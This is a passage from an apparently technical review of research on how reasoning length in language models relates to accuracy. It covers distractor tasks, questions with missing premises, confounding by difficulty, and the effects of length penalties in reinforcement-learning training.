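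Accuracy also held up on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, whose problems contain irrelevant information. But the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems whatever their budget, so this only weakly tests the effect of longer reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy declined on GSM8K, one of the four sets, but only after they forced small models to write many thousands of tokens.

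The researchers also tested models on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier project that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. So longer reasoning doesn't necessarily hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse.

Gema and colleagues were looking for failures, and they acknowledge that most of their tasks are synthetic. Their results show that inverse scaling occurs on some tasks, including some that are very easy for people, but not how often users would encounter such tasks.

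### What the study leaves open about training

Gema and colleagues suggest that current training "may have incentivized recognition of known problems and algorithms over correct reasoning". This is a hypothesis, because they tested already trained models and changed only the prompts, reasoning budgets and effort settings.

The differences between companies' models suggest that training matters. Claude models were easily distracted on the counting questions, while o3 was not. But the models also differ in size, design and pretraining data, and the companies haven't published enough about their training for anyone to isolate the cause. A model could also have learned from ordinary text, before any reinforcement learning, that a question with probabilities needs a calculation.

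*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) shows that training can change how a model responds to longer reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy collapsed as reasoning got longer. After standard reinforcement learning, it fluctuated with no clear benefit. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%, and adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%. Standard training seems to have reduced the problem but not removed it. The best chains were only about 35 to 40 tokens long, so the result may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens.

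### Working out hidden rules

Reasoning models can also go wrong without distractors. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short records of games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as one that let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The chess records usually contained 10 to 12 moves, and each piece appeared at least three times.

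Most models identified over 90% of the standard rules. On one of the invented chess rules, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The reasoning models also did worse on the invented rules in the other three games.

Jin and colleagues blame the reasoning steps. In their theory, when a model works on the wrong intermediate question, each step moves it further from the truth. Even good steps add noise, so there is a best length for the reasoning, as in other theories of accumulated errors. A wrong first guess about how a piece moves could easily make the rest of the reasoning wrong. They also report that guiding the models through the steps improved accuracy without retraining.

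However, the main comparison is between different models, not between shorter and longer reasoning by the same model. Some of the pairs are badly matched in size. The tested version of DeepSeek-R1 had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and the small Grok-3-Mini was paired with Grok-2. Size could therefore explain part of the gap, although it is a less likely explanation for o3's poor results. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each answer matched the true rule. The results are a reason to doubt that reasoning training helps with every kind of problem, but they provide little evidence about the effect of length.

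### Questions with missing information

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. An example is a question about how far someone runs in a week that doesn't give the length of each run. A good response would point out the missing fact and stop.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the altered problems were unsolvable. The table compares responses to the altered and original problems.

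| Model | Average tokens, original question | Average tokens, missing number | Pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a problem was missing a number, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, while the models without reasoning training wrote about the same amount. Most of the reasoning models were also less likely to decline to answer. But o1 declined more often than any of the models without reasoning training, so reasoning at length doesn't necessarily cause this failure.

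In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average at about the second step. It then reread the question, guessed at what the user might have meant and, in most cases, answered anyway. Given only "What is the value of a?", it generated thousands of tokens and answered 2. GPT-4o, which identified the expressions of doubt, may have counted passing remarks, but the difference between 95.5% and 16.5% is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

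Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning without adequate limits on length caused the problem, and that it spread when other models were fine-tuned on responses from models trained this way. They tested the second idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The fine-tuned model wrote much longer responses to GSM8K questions, whether or not a number was missing, and was less likely to decline to answer.

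The experiment shows how easily a model can pick up this behaviour, but it does not show that length was responsible. DeepSeek-R1 had declined only 6% of the formula questions, so nearly all the examples probably showed a model answering a question it should have declined. A model could learn to do that from short responses too. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models stopped declining after training only on questions with answers, which suggests that the reward itself is at least part of the cause.

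### Newer tests and newer models

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) comes closest to repeating Gema and colleagues' work. It applied their method of ranking five responses by length to four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were less accurate on two of the benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With distractors, longer responses were less accurate on all four, for every model. This supports the finding that irrelevant material makes long responses less reliable, but the comparison has the same weakness as before, because a confused model may write more.

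Several studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models at different effort settings and found that more reasoning mostly did not lower accuracy on the tasks they used. Those tasks differed from the ones Gema and colleagues used, so the studies can't show whether the newer models still make the same mistakes about apples and oranges.

*CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks involving conflicts between AI agents. Four models did significantly better at high effort than at low effort, with Claude Sonnet 5 gaining the most, at 7.0 percentage points. Five models, including Claude Opus 5, showed no significant change. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by 10.5 points. It failed 63 tasks at high effort that it had passed at low effort, and passed none that it had failed at low effort. The test's limit of 20 steps per task may explain this one-sided result, because at least some models used more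 steps at higher effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, ran out of steps in 0.8% of its attempts at low effort and 6.2% at high effort.

In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), models had to interpret expressions whose meaning depends on context, such as "this" or "here". GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort setting. Accuracy fell with more effort in three cases: from high to maximum for Claude Opus 4.6, from low to high for Gemini 3 Pro, and from medium to high for Gemini 3 Flash. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro varied by less than 0.03 across all settings, so any harm to those two models was small.

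Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made even less difference in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models had to choose the right meaning of a word. GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points and Grok 4.3 lost 0.2, though the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3.

Even when longer reasoning raises accuracy, a model's success can still depend heavily on how a problem is presented. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what, and on different versions with the same logical content. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original problems by 20.6 points, and medium and high effort kept it nearly perfect up to size 1,024. At size 2,048, the largest size tested, the model at high effort solved 94% of the original problems but only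 65% of the equivalent versions.

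## Whether length causes the errors or goes with harder questions

Wrong answers tend to be much longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens on its correct MATH-500 answers and 11,519 on its wrong ones. Models without reasoning training show a similar pattern, with Phi-4 averaging 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong. One explanation they offer is that a model can get stuck, for instance by repeating itself endlessly, and is then unlikely to reach a correct answer. If the risk of getting stuck is high, writing more gives the model more chances to do so.

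But these averages combine easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question 20 times each, with these invented results.

| Question | Response length | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 tokens | 8 | 2 |
| Easy | 1,500 tokens | 10 | 0 |
| Hard | 6,000 tokens | 1 | 9 |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens | 3 | 7 |

Within each question, longer responses are right more often. But when the two questions are combined, correct answers average 2,500 tokens and wrong ones 6,944, because nearly all the wrong answers come from the hard question, where every response is long.

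Difficulty lengthens responses even when the answers are right. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each question ten times. One of them, DeepScaler, averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models always got right, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaler always got right.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.576 between response length in tokens and accuracy on a set of puzzles, and attributed it mainly to difficulty. From the easiest puzzles to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, while the tested models' average responses grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because a weaker model's lack of ability could explain both its longer responses and its errors. In *OckBench* (2025),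 for example, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% right, while a far larger model in the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5%.

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) tried to adjust for difficulty in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* by sorting 4,428 olympiad-level problems into four difficulty tiers and six areas of mathematics. After they adjusted for both, each extra 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. But each tier still contains easier and harder problems, and people's ratings may not match how hard the problems are for a model. Ballon and colleagues accept that models may simply reason longer on problems they can't solve.

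The paper's own results show that extra reasoning does not cause the drop in accuracy. Going from medium to high effort at least doubled o3-mini's reasoning tokens and raised its accuracy by about four points. If every extra 1,000 tokens had lowered accuracy by two points, o3-mini should have done worse at high effort.

### Comparing responses to the same question

Comparing many responses to the same question controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) compares the shortest, the longest and a random response out of 20 per question from each of four reasoning models. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

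| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Counting GPQA Diamond as well, there were 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The longest response was less accurate than a random one in all 16, and the shortest was more accurate in 12. Hassid and colleagues left out responses that hit the token limit before finishing their reasoning, so unfinished responses can't explain the gaps.

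The difference in length disappeared on the hardest third of the GPQA questions. There, QwQ-32B's correct chains averaged 11,100 tokens and its wrong ones 10,600, while DeepSeek-R1's correct and wrong chains both averaged 17,900. GPQA is multiple choice, so many of the correct answers to these questions may be lucky guesses, and the chains that led to them would tend to be as long as the wrong ones.

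Very short responses can also be less accurate. When Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses by length, accuracy peaked at the second shortest in two of their four combinations of model and benchmark, at the fourth shortest in one, and at the shortest in the other. They capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000. The cap therefore probably cut off many of the longest responses, which would exaggerate how much accuracy falls with length.

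Another study that found a peak has a statistical problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models and found that length mattered mainly on questions a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, since accuracy can't vary much on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses. But the study measured length in standard deviations from that same average. If a question has only four correct responses, none of them can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from their average, so every response further out must be wrong. This would produce a peak even if length had no effect, although the problem shrinks as the number of correct responses grows.

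Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, avoided this by subtracting each question's average length and average accuracy before looking for a correlation. Using 16 responses per question from ten reasoning models, they found that longer responses tended to be less accurate for most models. The pattern was clearest on harder mathematics questions and mixed on easier ones. Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, found that the longer half of the responses to each GPQA question was about as accurate as the shorter half. This may be partly because the two halves differ less in length than the shortest and longest of 20 responses do.

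### When trouble makes a response longer

Even two responses to the same question can differ in more than length. As with Gema and colleagues' ranked responses, an early mistake may make an attempt both long and wrong.

This alone could produce gaps as large as the ones Hassid and colleagues found. Suppose 70% of attempts go smoothly, take 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 30% go wrong early, take 12,000 to 20,000 tokens and are right 20% of the time. Overall, 69% of responses are right. Among 20 responses, the shortest is almost certain to come from the first group and the longest from the second, so their accuracy differs by about 70 points, even though length has no effect within either group. Stopping the longer attempts at 8,000 tokens would not make them 90% accurate.

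Hassid and colleagues' counts of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" fit this account. The 32-billion-parameter model used these words an average of 95 times in correct mathematics chains and 352 times in wrong ones. Wrong chains usually contained more of them even among chains of similar length. But unnecessary second-guessing would also produce more of these words, so the counts don't show which came first.

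Feng and colleagues suspected that errors came from the share of steps spent on approaches the model later abandoned, rather than from length. That share predicted errors more consistently than length did. To test this, they took 80 wrong chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and cut each one off just after an abandoned approach. The model then continued each chain eight times from the text as it stood, eight times with a short summary in place of the abandoned approach, and eight times with the approach removed.

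| Model and abandoned approach | Kept in full | Summarised | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text while keeping the question and model the same. It shows that a failed attempt can make later reasoning less reliable. It is less clear whether the attempt's length matters. Shortening the attempt to a summary brought most of the benefit in three of the four rows, but only about a sixth for gpt-oss-120b's first abandoned approach.

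All of these chains had ended in a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues did not test whether removing a similar amount of ordinary text from them would have helped as much. It might have, since *Re²* found that keeping less of a failed chain generally made a new continuation more accurate.

They also count a selection test as causal evidence. They sampled 64 responses per question and submitted the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Submitting the shortest response also helped most models. But choosing among finished responses doesn't change how the model reasoned in any of them, so this test shows only that length and the share of abandoned steps predict which answers are right.

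### Longer responses that follow the same plan

If length itself does harm, a wordier version of the same reasoning should be less accurate. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this on 25 models, most of them reasoning models. They sampled many responses to each question and looked for pairs in which one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other but followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't compare answers.

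Across all of Qwen3-4B's responses, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. When Wang and Reid compared only responses with the same plan, the correlation almost disappeared. For 13 reasoning models not released by DeepSeek, longer responses were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 0. For five models that DeepSeek derived from R1, longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results for both groups.

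The content of the extra text seems to matter more than the amount. When a longer response succeeded and its shorter partner failed, the extra text was more likely to include checking. Restating or elaborating on earlier steps made no difference. In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded concise solutions with fluent but irrelevant text and gave them to six models. The models were about as accurate as with the concise solutions alone, and 2 to 25 points less accurate than with real reasoning of similar length.

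Wang and Reid go too far in concluding that the apparent penalty for overthinking "dissolves", because a model can also overthink by changing its plan, as when it reaches a correct solution and then tries another method. The comparison would leave out such cases, since the short and long responses would follow different plans. So the study is good evidence that wordiness does little harm, but it doesn't show that continuing to search after finding an answer is safe.

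### How many tokens a question needs

Too little reasoning can cause errors. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested 31 instructions on models without reasoning training. Most were meant to shorten responses, such as "Be concise" or a word limit. On a set of mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the answer, using about 10 tokens. It scored 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar, and 81% with 586 tokens when told to think step by step.

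Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity", the minimum response length a given model needs to answer it correctly. In their idealised version, the model always answers correctly at or above that length and never below it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one MATH-500 question had a threshold of about 53 tokens, and this threshold held for all but two of the 31 instructions. Across models and benchmarks, the best threshold for each question separated right from wrong answers about 90% to 97% of the time.

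The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, which makes that fit less impressive than it sounds. If a model answers a question correctly under 28 of the 31 instructions, a threshold low enough to predict success every time will be right 90% of the time. The responses were also only a few hundred tokens long, so the results don't show whether length does harm at 20,000 tokens. But the low scores for answers without reasoning show that most of these models needed some intermediate steps.

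Lee and colleagues conclude that length matters far more than the form of the reasoning. This doesn't contradict Wang and Reid's findings, because a model told to drop grammar can still write down the calculation, while a model limited to ten tokens can't. Below the minimum length, shortening a response probably removes necessary content, and above it, extra words make little difference.

The minimum also depends on the model. According to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with an average of 6,066 tokens but 53.5% with a limit of 1,024. Phi-4, the version without reasoning training, scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens. So the problems didn't require thousands of tokens, but Phi-4-reasoning often hadn't finished when it reached the limit.

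*Critical Thinking* examined which features of a task go with a longer best length, meaning the response length at which a model is most accurate. It treats each task as a simple machine that moves between states as it reads its input. To decide whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s, for example, the machine takes five steps but has only two states, "even" and "odd". Across 11 models, the best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states. On new problems, keeping only responses near the predicted best length raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.5%.

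However, most of the models ran without random sampling, so they would normally give the same response to a problem each time. The short and long responses therefore came mainly from different problems. Matching the problems by steps and states makes them more alike, but some may still have been harder than others. The study shows that models tend to need more tokens for tasks with more steps, but it doesn't show that a longer response to the same problem would have been worse.

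### Natural, requested and forced length

Hu and colleagues cite five studies as evidence that accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. But these studies compared lengths in different ways. Su and colleagues ranked a model's natural responses by length, Ghosal and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait", and Gema and colleagues both ranked natural responses and requested larger reasoning budgets.

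| Source of the extra length | What it can show | Other possible explanations for a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation between questions | Whether long responses are more often wrong | Harder questions |
| Natural variation within a question | Which of several responses is more likely to be right | An attempt that went wrong early |
| A larger requested budget | How the request changes accuracy | The request suggests that the question is harder than it looks |
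| Forced continuation | What happens when a model has to continue after trying to stop | The unfamiliar prompt to continue, as well as the extra reasoning |

Natural and requested length can even have opposite relationships with accuracy, as they did for several models on Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles. When they do, the requested budget is better evidence of what more reasoning does, because attempts in which the model struggles are included at every budget.

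A developer can use the within-question results to predict errors without knowing the cause. For example, Hassid and colleagues start several responses at once, stop when the first three finish reasoning, and take a majority vote among them. For the same number of reasoning tokens, this was more accurate on the mathematics competitions than voting among all the responses. However, the within-question results don't show that a long response would have been right if the model had stopped sooner.

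Experiments that changed the amount of reasoning provide stronger evidence of harm. Examples include Gema and colleagues' counting task, Zhao and colleagues' factual questions and Ghosal and colleagues' forced continuation. But each effect applies to particular models and tasks, and in many other tests a larger reasoning budget helped or made no difference.

Length is also linked to errors in models without reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well length separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for models without reasoning training. Long wrong answers are therefore not, by themselves, a sign that reinforcement learning has taught a model bad habits. Testing that requires comparing models whose training treated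 length differently.

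## What happened when training shortened or lengthened reasoning

Several research teams have trained copies of the same model with different incentives for length, usually by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. A penalty that shortens responses without lowering accuracy saves money. Further training often raises accuracy whatever it does to length, so to show that the penalty also makes a model more reliable, researchers have to compare the penalised model with a copy trained the same way without it. Only some of the studies did this.

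### How a length penalty works

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, propose a simple version. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer of L tokens earns

R = 1 + α/L^γ

where α and γ are positive constants. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer of 400 tokens earns 1 + 4/20 = 1.20, and one of 10,000 tokens earns 1 + 4/100 = 1.04. Strictly speaking, this is a bonus for short answers, but only the differences between rewards matter in training.

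Their algorithm calculates a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same question. The table shows this calculation for a group of two correct responses, and for the same group with a wrong response added.

| Response | Reward | Advantage, both correct | Advantage, with a wrong response added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 1.20 | +0.16 | +0.68 |
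| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1.04 | −0.16 | +0.44 |
| Wrong | 0 | | −1.12 |

When every response in a group is correct, they differ only in length, so training makes the long one less likely. If the group also includes a wrong answer, training makes both correct responses more likely, though it reinforces the short one more.

The penalty for adding tokens also shrinks as responses get longer. It is about 0.06 for going from 400 tokens to 800, but less than 0.001 for going from 9,600 to 10,000. Since models tend to write more on hard questions, the penalty mostly affects easy ones.

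Other penalties handle difficulty differently. A standardised penalty measures how many standard deviations a correct response's length is from the average for correct responses to the same question. If the correct responses to an easy question range evenly from 300 to 600 tokens and those to a hard one from 7,000 to 10,000, the longest response to each question loses the same amount of reward. An adaptive penalty multiplies a response's length by the share of responses to the question that are correct, so extra tokens reduce the reward most on questions the model nearly always gets right.

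### Training the same models to different lengths

The most direct comparison is in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. The researchers trained three models on mathematics problems: Qwen3-1.7B, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They also trained the DeepSeek-derived model on programming problems. For each model and subject, the runs differed only in how they controlled length, with the same questions, number of training steps and cap of 16,000 tokens per response.

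The experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared GRPO's averaging and DAPO's, neither with a length penalty, against three methods that favour short correct answers, each at several strengths. Two were the standardised and adaptive penalties. The third gives short correct responses more weight in the update but never makes a correct response less likely. The experiments on the other models and on programming used only DAPO's averaging and the adaptive penalty.

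In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and both programming ones. The decline was steepest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where it scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens under its best penalty, and 19.5% with responses of over 12,000 tokens under no penalty.

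The researchers checked two other explanations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models with strong penalties process fewer tokens per training step, so they might have learned less, but they still did worse than models with moderate penalties when every run had the same computing time. Long responses might have failed because they hit the 32,000-token limit used for testing, but the pattern remained when the researchers doubled that limit.

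There were exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B was as accurate without a penalty as with its best one, or slightly more so. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with response length across the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

The researchers suggest that AIME 2025 is harder, so even the longest responses hadn't reached the length at which accuracy starts to fall. That fits the theory that harder problems need longer reasoning. But Qwen3-4B-Base without a penalty apparently scored about 21.5% on AIME 2025, slightly more than its 19.5% on AIME 2024, so the 2025 problems don't seem to have been harder for that model. Each contest has only 30 problems, and the 5.2-point fall on AIME 2024 amounts to about one and a half of them, so the difference between the contests may depend on a few problems.

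### Right more often, but less consistently

The same study measured mode accuracy, or how often a model's most frequent answer is correct. It measured dispersion as the share of responses that gave any other answer. In most settings, mode accuracy kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or begun to fall. Dispersion also rose with length.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two versions of a model each answer four questions ten times.

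| | Version trained with a penalty | Version trained without one |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 correct | 8 correct |
| Question 2 | 10 correct | 7 correct |
| Question 3 | 6 correct | 6 correct |
| Question 4 | 1 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer | 4 correct, no wrong answer more than twice |
| Sample accuracy | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Mode accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Responses outside the most frequent answer | 15% | 37.5% |

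Without a penalty, the model can correctly answer the fourth question, but it occasionally makes mistakes on questions that the penalised version always gets right. The penalised version would be better for someone who asks each question once, and the unpenalised version for someone who asks many times and takes the most frequent answer.

This result complicates the worry that long reasoning teaches models flawed methods. A flawed method applied every time should have made the models' most frequent answers wrong more often, but they were right more often. The result also differs from Ghosal and colleagues' bell-curve account, in which extra thinking spreads the answers around a fixed centre, because here the centre moved towards the correct answer.

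But the loss of consistency matters to anyone who asks only once, and recovering the benefit by voting takes a lot of computation. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each AIME problem, which at 12,000 tokens each comes to nearly 770,000 tokens per problem.

Very short reasoning can also scatter answers. For Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, dispersion on the benchmarks examined most closely was lowest at about the length where single responses were most accurate, and higher for shorter responses because the models hadn't converged on an answer. But for Qwen3-4B-Base, dispersion on MATH-500 rose steadily with length.

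Some of the scatter among long responses may come from responses that never finish, since a response without a final answer can't agree with the most frequent answer. Doubling the token limit barely reduced the share of responses that hit the limit, which suggests that many of them were repeating themselves or otherwise unable to stop.

### Why a penalty might raise accuracy

It is odd that a length penalty can raise accuracy, because an outcome reward already favours whatever makes a single response more likely to be correct. If training produced the best possible behaviour, adding a penalty could not improve accuracy on the training questions. The gain must therefore come from how training works in practice, or from how well the learned behaviour carries over to new questions.

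The penalty may give the model more to learn from, because it separates short responses from long ones even when all the responses to a question are correct. The model could therefore learn to answer easy questions more directly, with fewer chances to go wrong. Alternatively, the runs may have been too short. They lasted between 180 and 480 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a model without a penalty might have become more consistent with further training. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

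The results are the best evidence so far that how training treats reasoning length can affect reliability, but they come from models of at most four billion parameters, with a cap of 16,000 tokens. The researchers also appear to have used only one completed run per setting, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

The runs without a penalty didn't reward length either. The study therefore shows that restraining length can help, but it doesn't show that a formula favouring length does harm. The earlier results from length bonuses and corrected formulas are mixed on that question.

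### When a penalty works against correct answers

In the worked example above, a correct response of 10,000 tokens got a negative advantage because the other response was correct and shorter. Training would then make the long response less likely, including any careful steps the model might need on a harder question. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one way that length penalties lower accuracy.

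Tan and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which training makes a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a reward formula gives −1 to a response that exceeds the length limit and 0 to an ordinary wrong answer. If a model produces one wrong answer and three responses that are too long, the average reward is −0.75. The wrong answer then has an advantage of 0.75 over the average, so training reinforces it. Tan and colleagues prevent both errors by adjusting the advantages so that correct answers always have positive ones and wrong answers never do.

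Their method also targets reasoning that comes after a model has found the answer. A second language model finds the first sentence that reaches the correct answer. The tokens after that point get less credit if they contain a lot of rechecking or switching between approaches. One redundant step cuts their credit to about 80% of the usual amount, and ten cut it to about 50%.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with this method and compared it with a copy trained with ordinary GRPO.

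| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with the length controls |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0%, 9,913 tokens | 52.7%, 6,580 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 42.0%, 10,709 tokens | 39.2%, 7,092 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 88.1%, 5,613 tokens | 90.5%, 3,215 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 3,527 tokens | 94.4%, 2,318 tokens |

The controls made responses at least a third shorter on every benchmark. Accuracy improved slightly on the two easier benchmarks and fell by two to three points on the harder ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also lost two to three points on the AIME contests. The tests limited the context to 16,000 tokens, which put longer responses at a disadvantage, so the loss of accuracy on hard problems could be larger with a higher limit.

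Ling and colleagues found that the choice of length penalty affects accuracy on hard problems. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,200 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 54.7% before this training, 48.7% after it with a standardised penalty and 55.7% after it with their own formula. Both penalties shortened the responses by roughly a quarter. This supports the idea that a penalty should fade on long responses, although the two formulas differed by only about two of the contest's 30 problems.

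On GSM8K questions, Ling and colleagues' formula cut the average response from 1,629 tokens to 218, while accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. That would be a good trade for many uses, but it doesn't make the model more reliable. A smaller model became more accurate on all three benchmarks, but they compared it with the original model, not with one trained on the same questions without a penalty, so the training itself may have produced the gain.

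Simply asking for brevity was less effective. When told to write as little as possible, the original seven-billion-parameter model gave slightly longer responses on AIME 2024, and its accuracy fell to 49.7%.

A method meant to shorten reasoning can also lengthen it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tried to reproduce a published technique that samples 16 responses to each question and trains only on the eight shortest. Responses were longer than with no length control. The researchers suspect that discarding long responses also removed the long wrong answers, so the model never learned to avoid them.

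### Shortening reasoning with eight problems

Fatemi and colleagues shortened reasoning without any length penalty. By their account, PPO lengthens responses while a model keeps failing and shortens them once it sometimes succeeds. They therefore recommend training in two phases, first on difficult problems to build ability and then on problems the model can already solve at least occasionally.

The researchers tested the second phase by training two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, each with PPO on just eight of the hardest MATH problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned −0.5, and a response without an answer in the required box earned −1.

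| Benchmark | 1.5-billion-parameter model, before → after | 7-billion-parameter model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: accuracy | 84.2% → 81.0% | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| MATH-500: tokens | 4,842 → 1,965 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024: accuracy | 32.5% → 30.0% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AIME 2024: tokens | 12,104 → 6,752 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023: accuracy | 70.6% → 69.4% | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| AMC 2023: tokens | 7,847 → 2,936 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
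| MMLU-STEM (science and engineering): accuracy | 40.6% → 53.1% | 50.7% → 58.1% |
| MMLU-STEM: tokens | 2,597 → 821 | 1,093 → 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the smaller model's responses were 54% shorter and the larger model's were 40% shorter. Both models lost between one and just over three points of accuracy on every mathematics benchmark, although Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved. Only the science and engineering questions raised the average.

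That gain is large, and training on eight mathematics problems can't have taught the models much biology or electrical engineering. They more likely learned to finish and to put an answer in the box that the grading program checks, since leaving it empty earned the lowest reward. That would help users, but it would not show that shorter reasoning is sounder.

A test at temperature zero gives better evidence that the extra training made the model more reliable. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70% on MATH-500, while the version with the extra training got 81%. On AIME 2024, the scores were 13.3% and 23.3%, or four problems and seven. The original model may have been more prone to endless repetition. With ordinary sampling, however, the original was slightly more accurate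 on both benchmarks.

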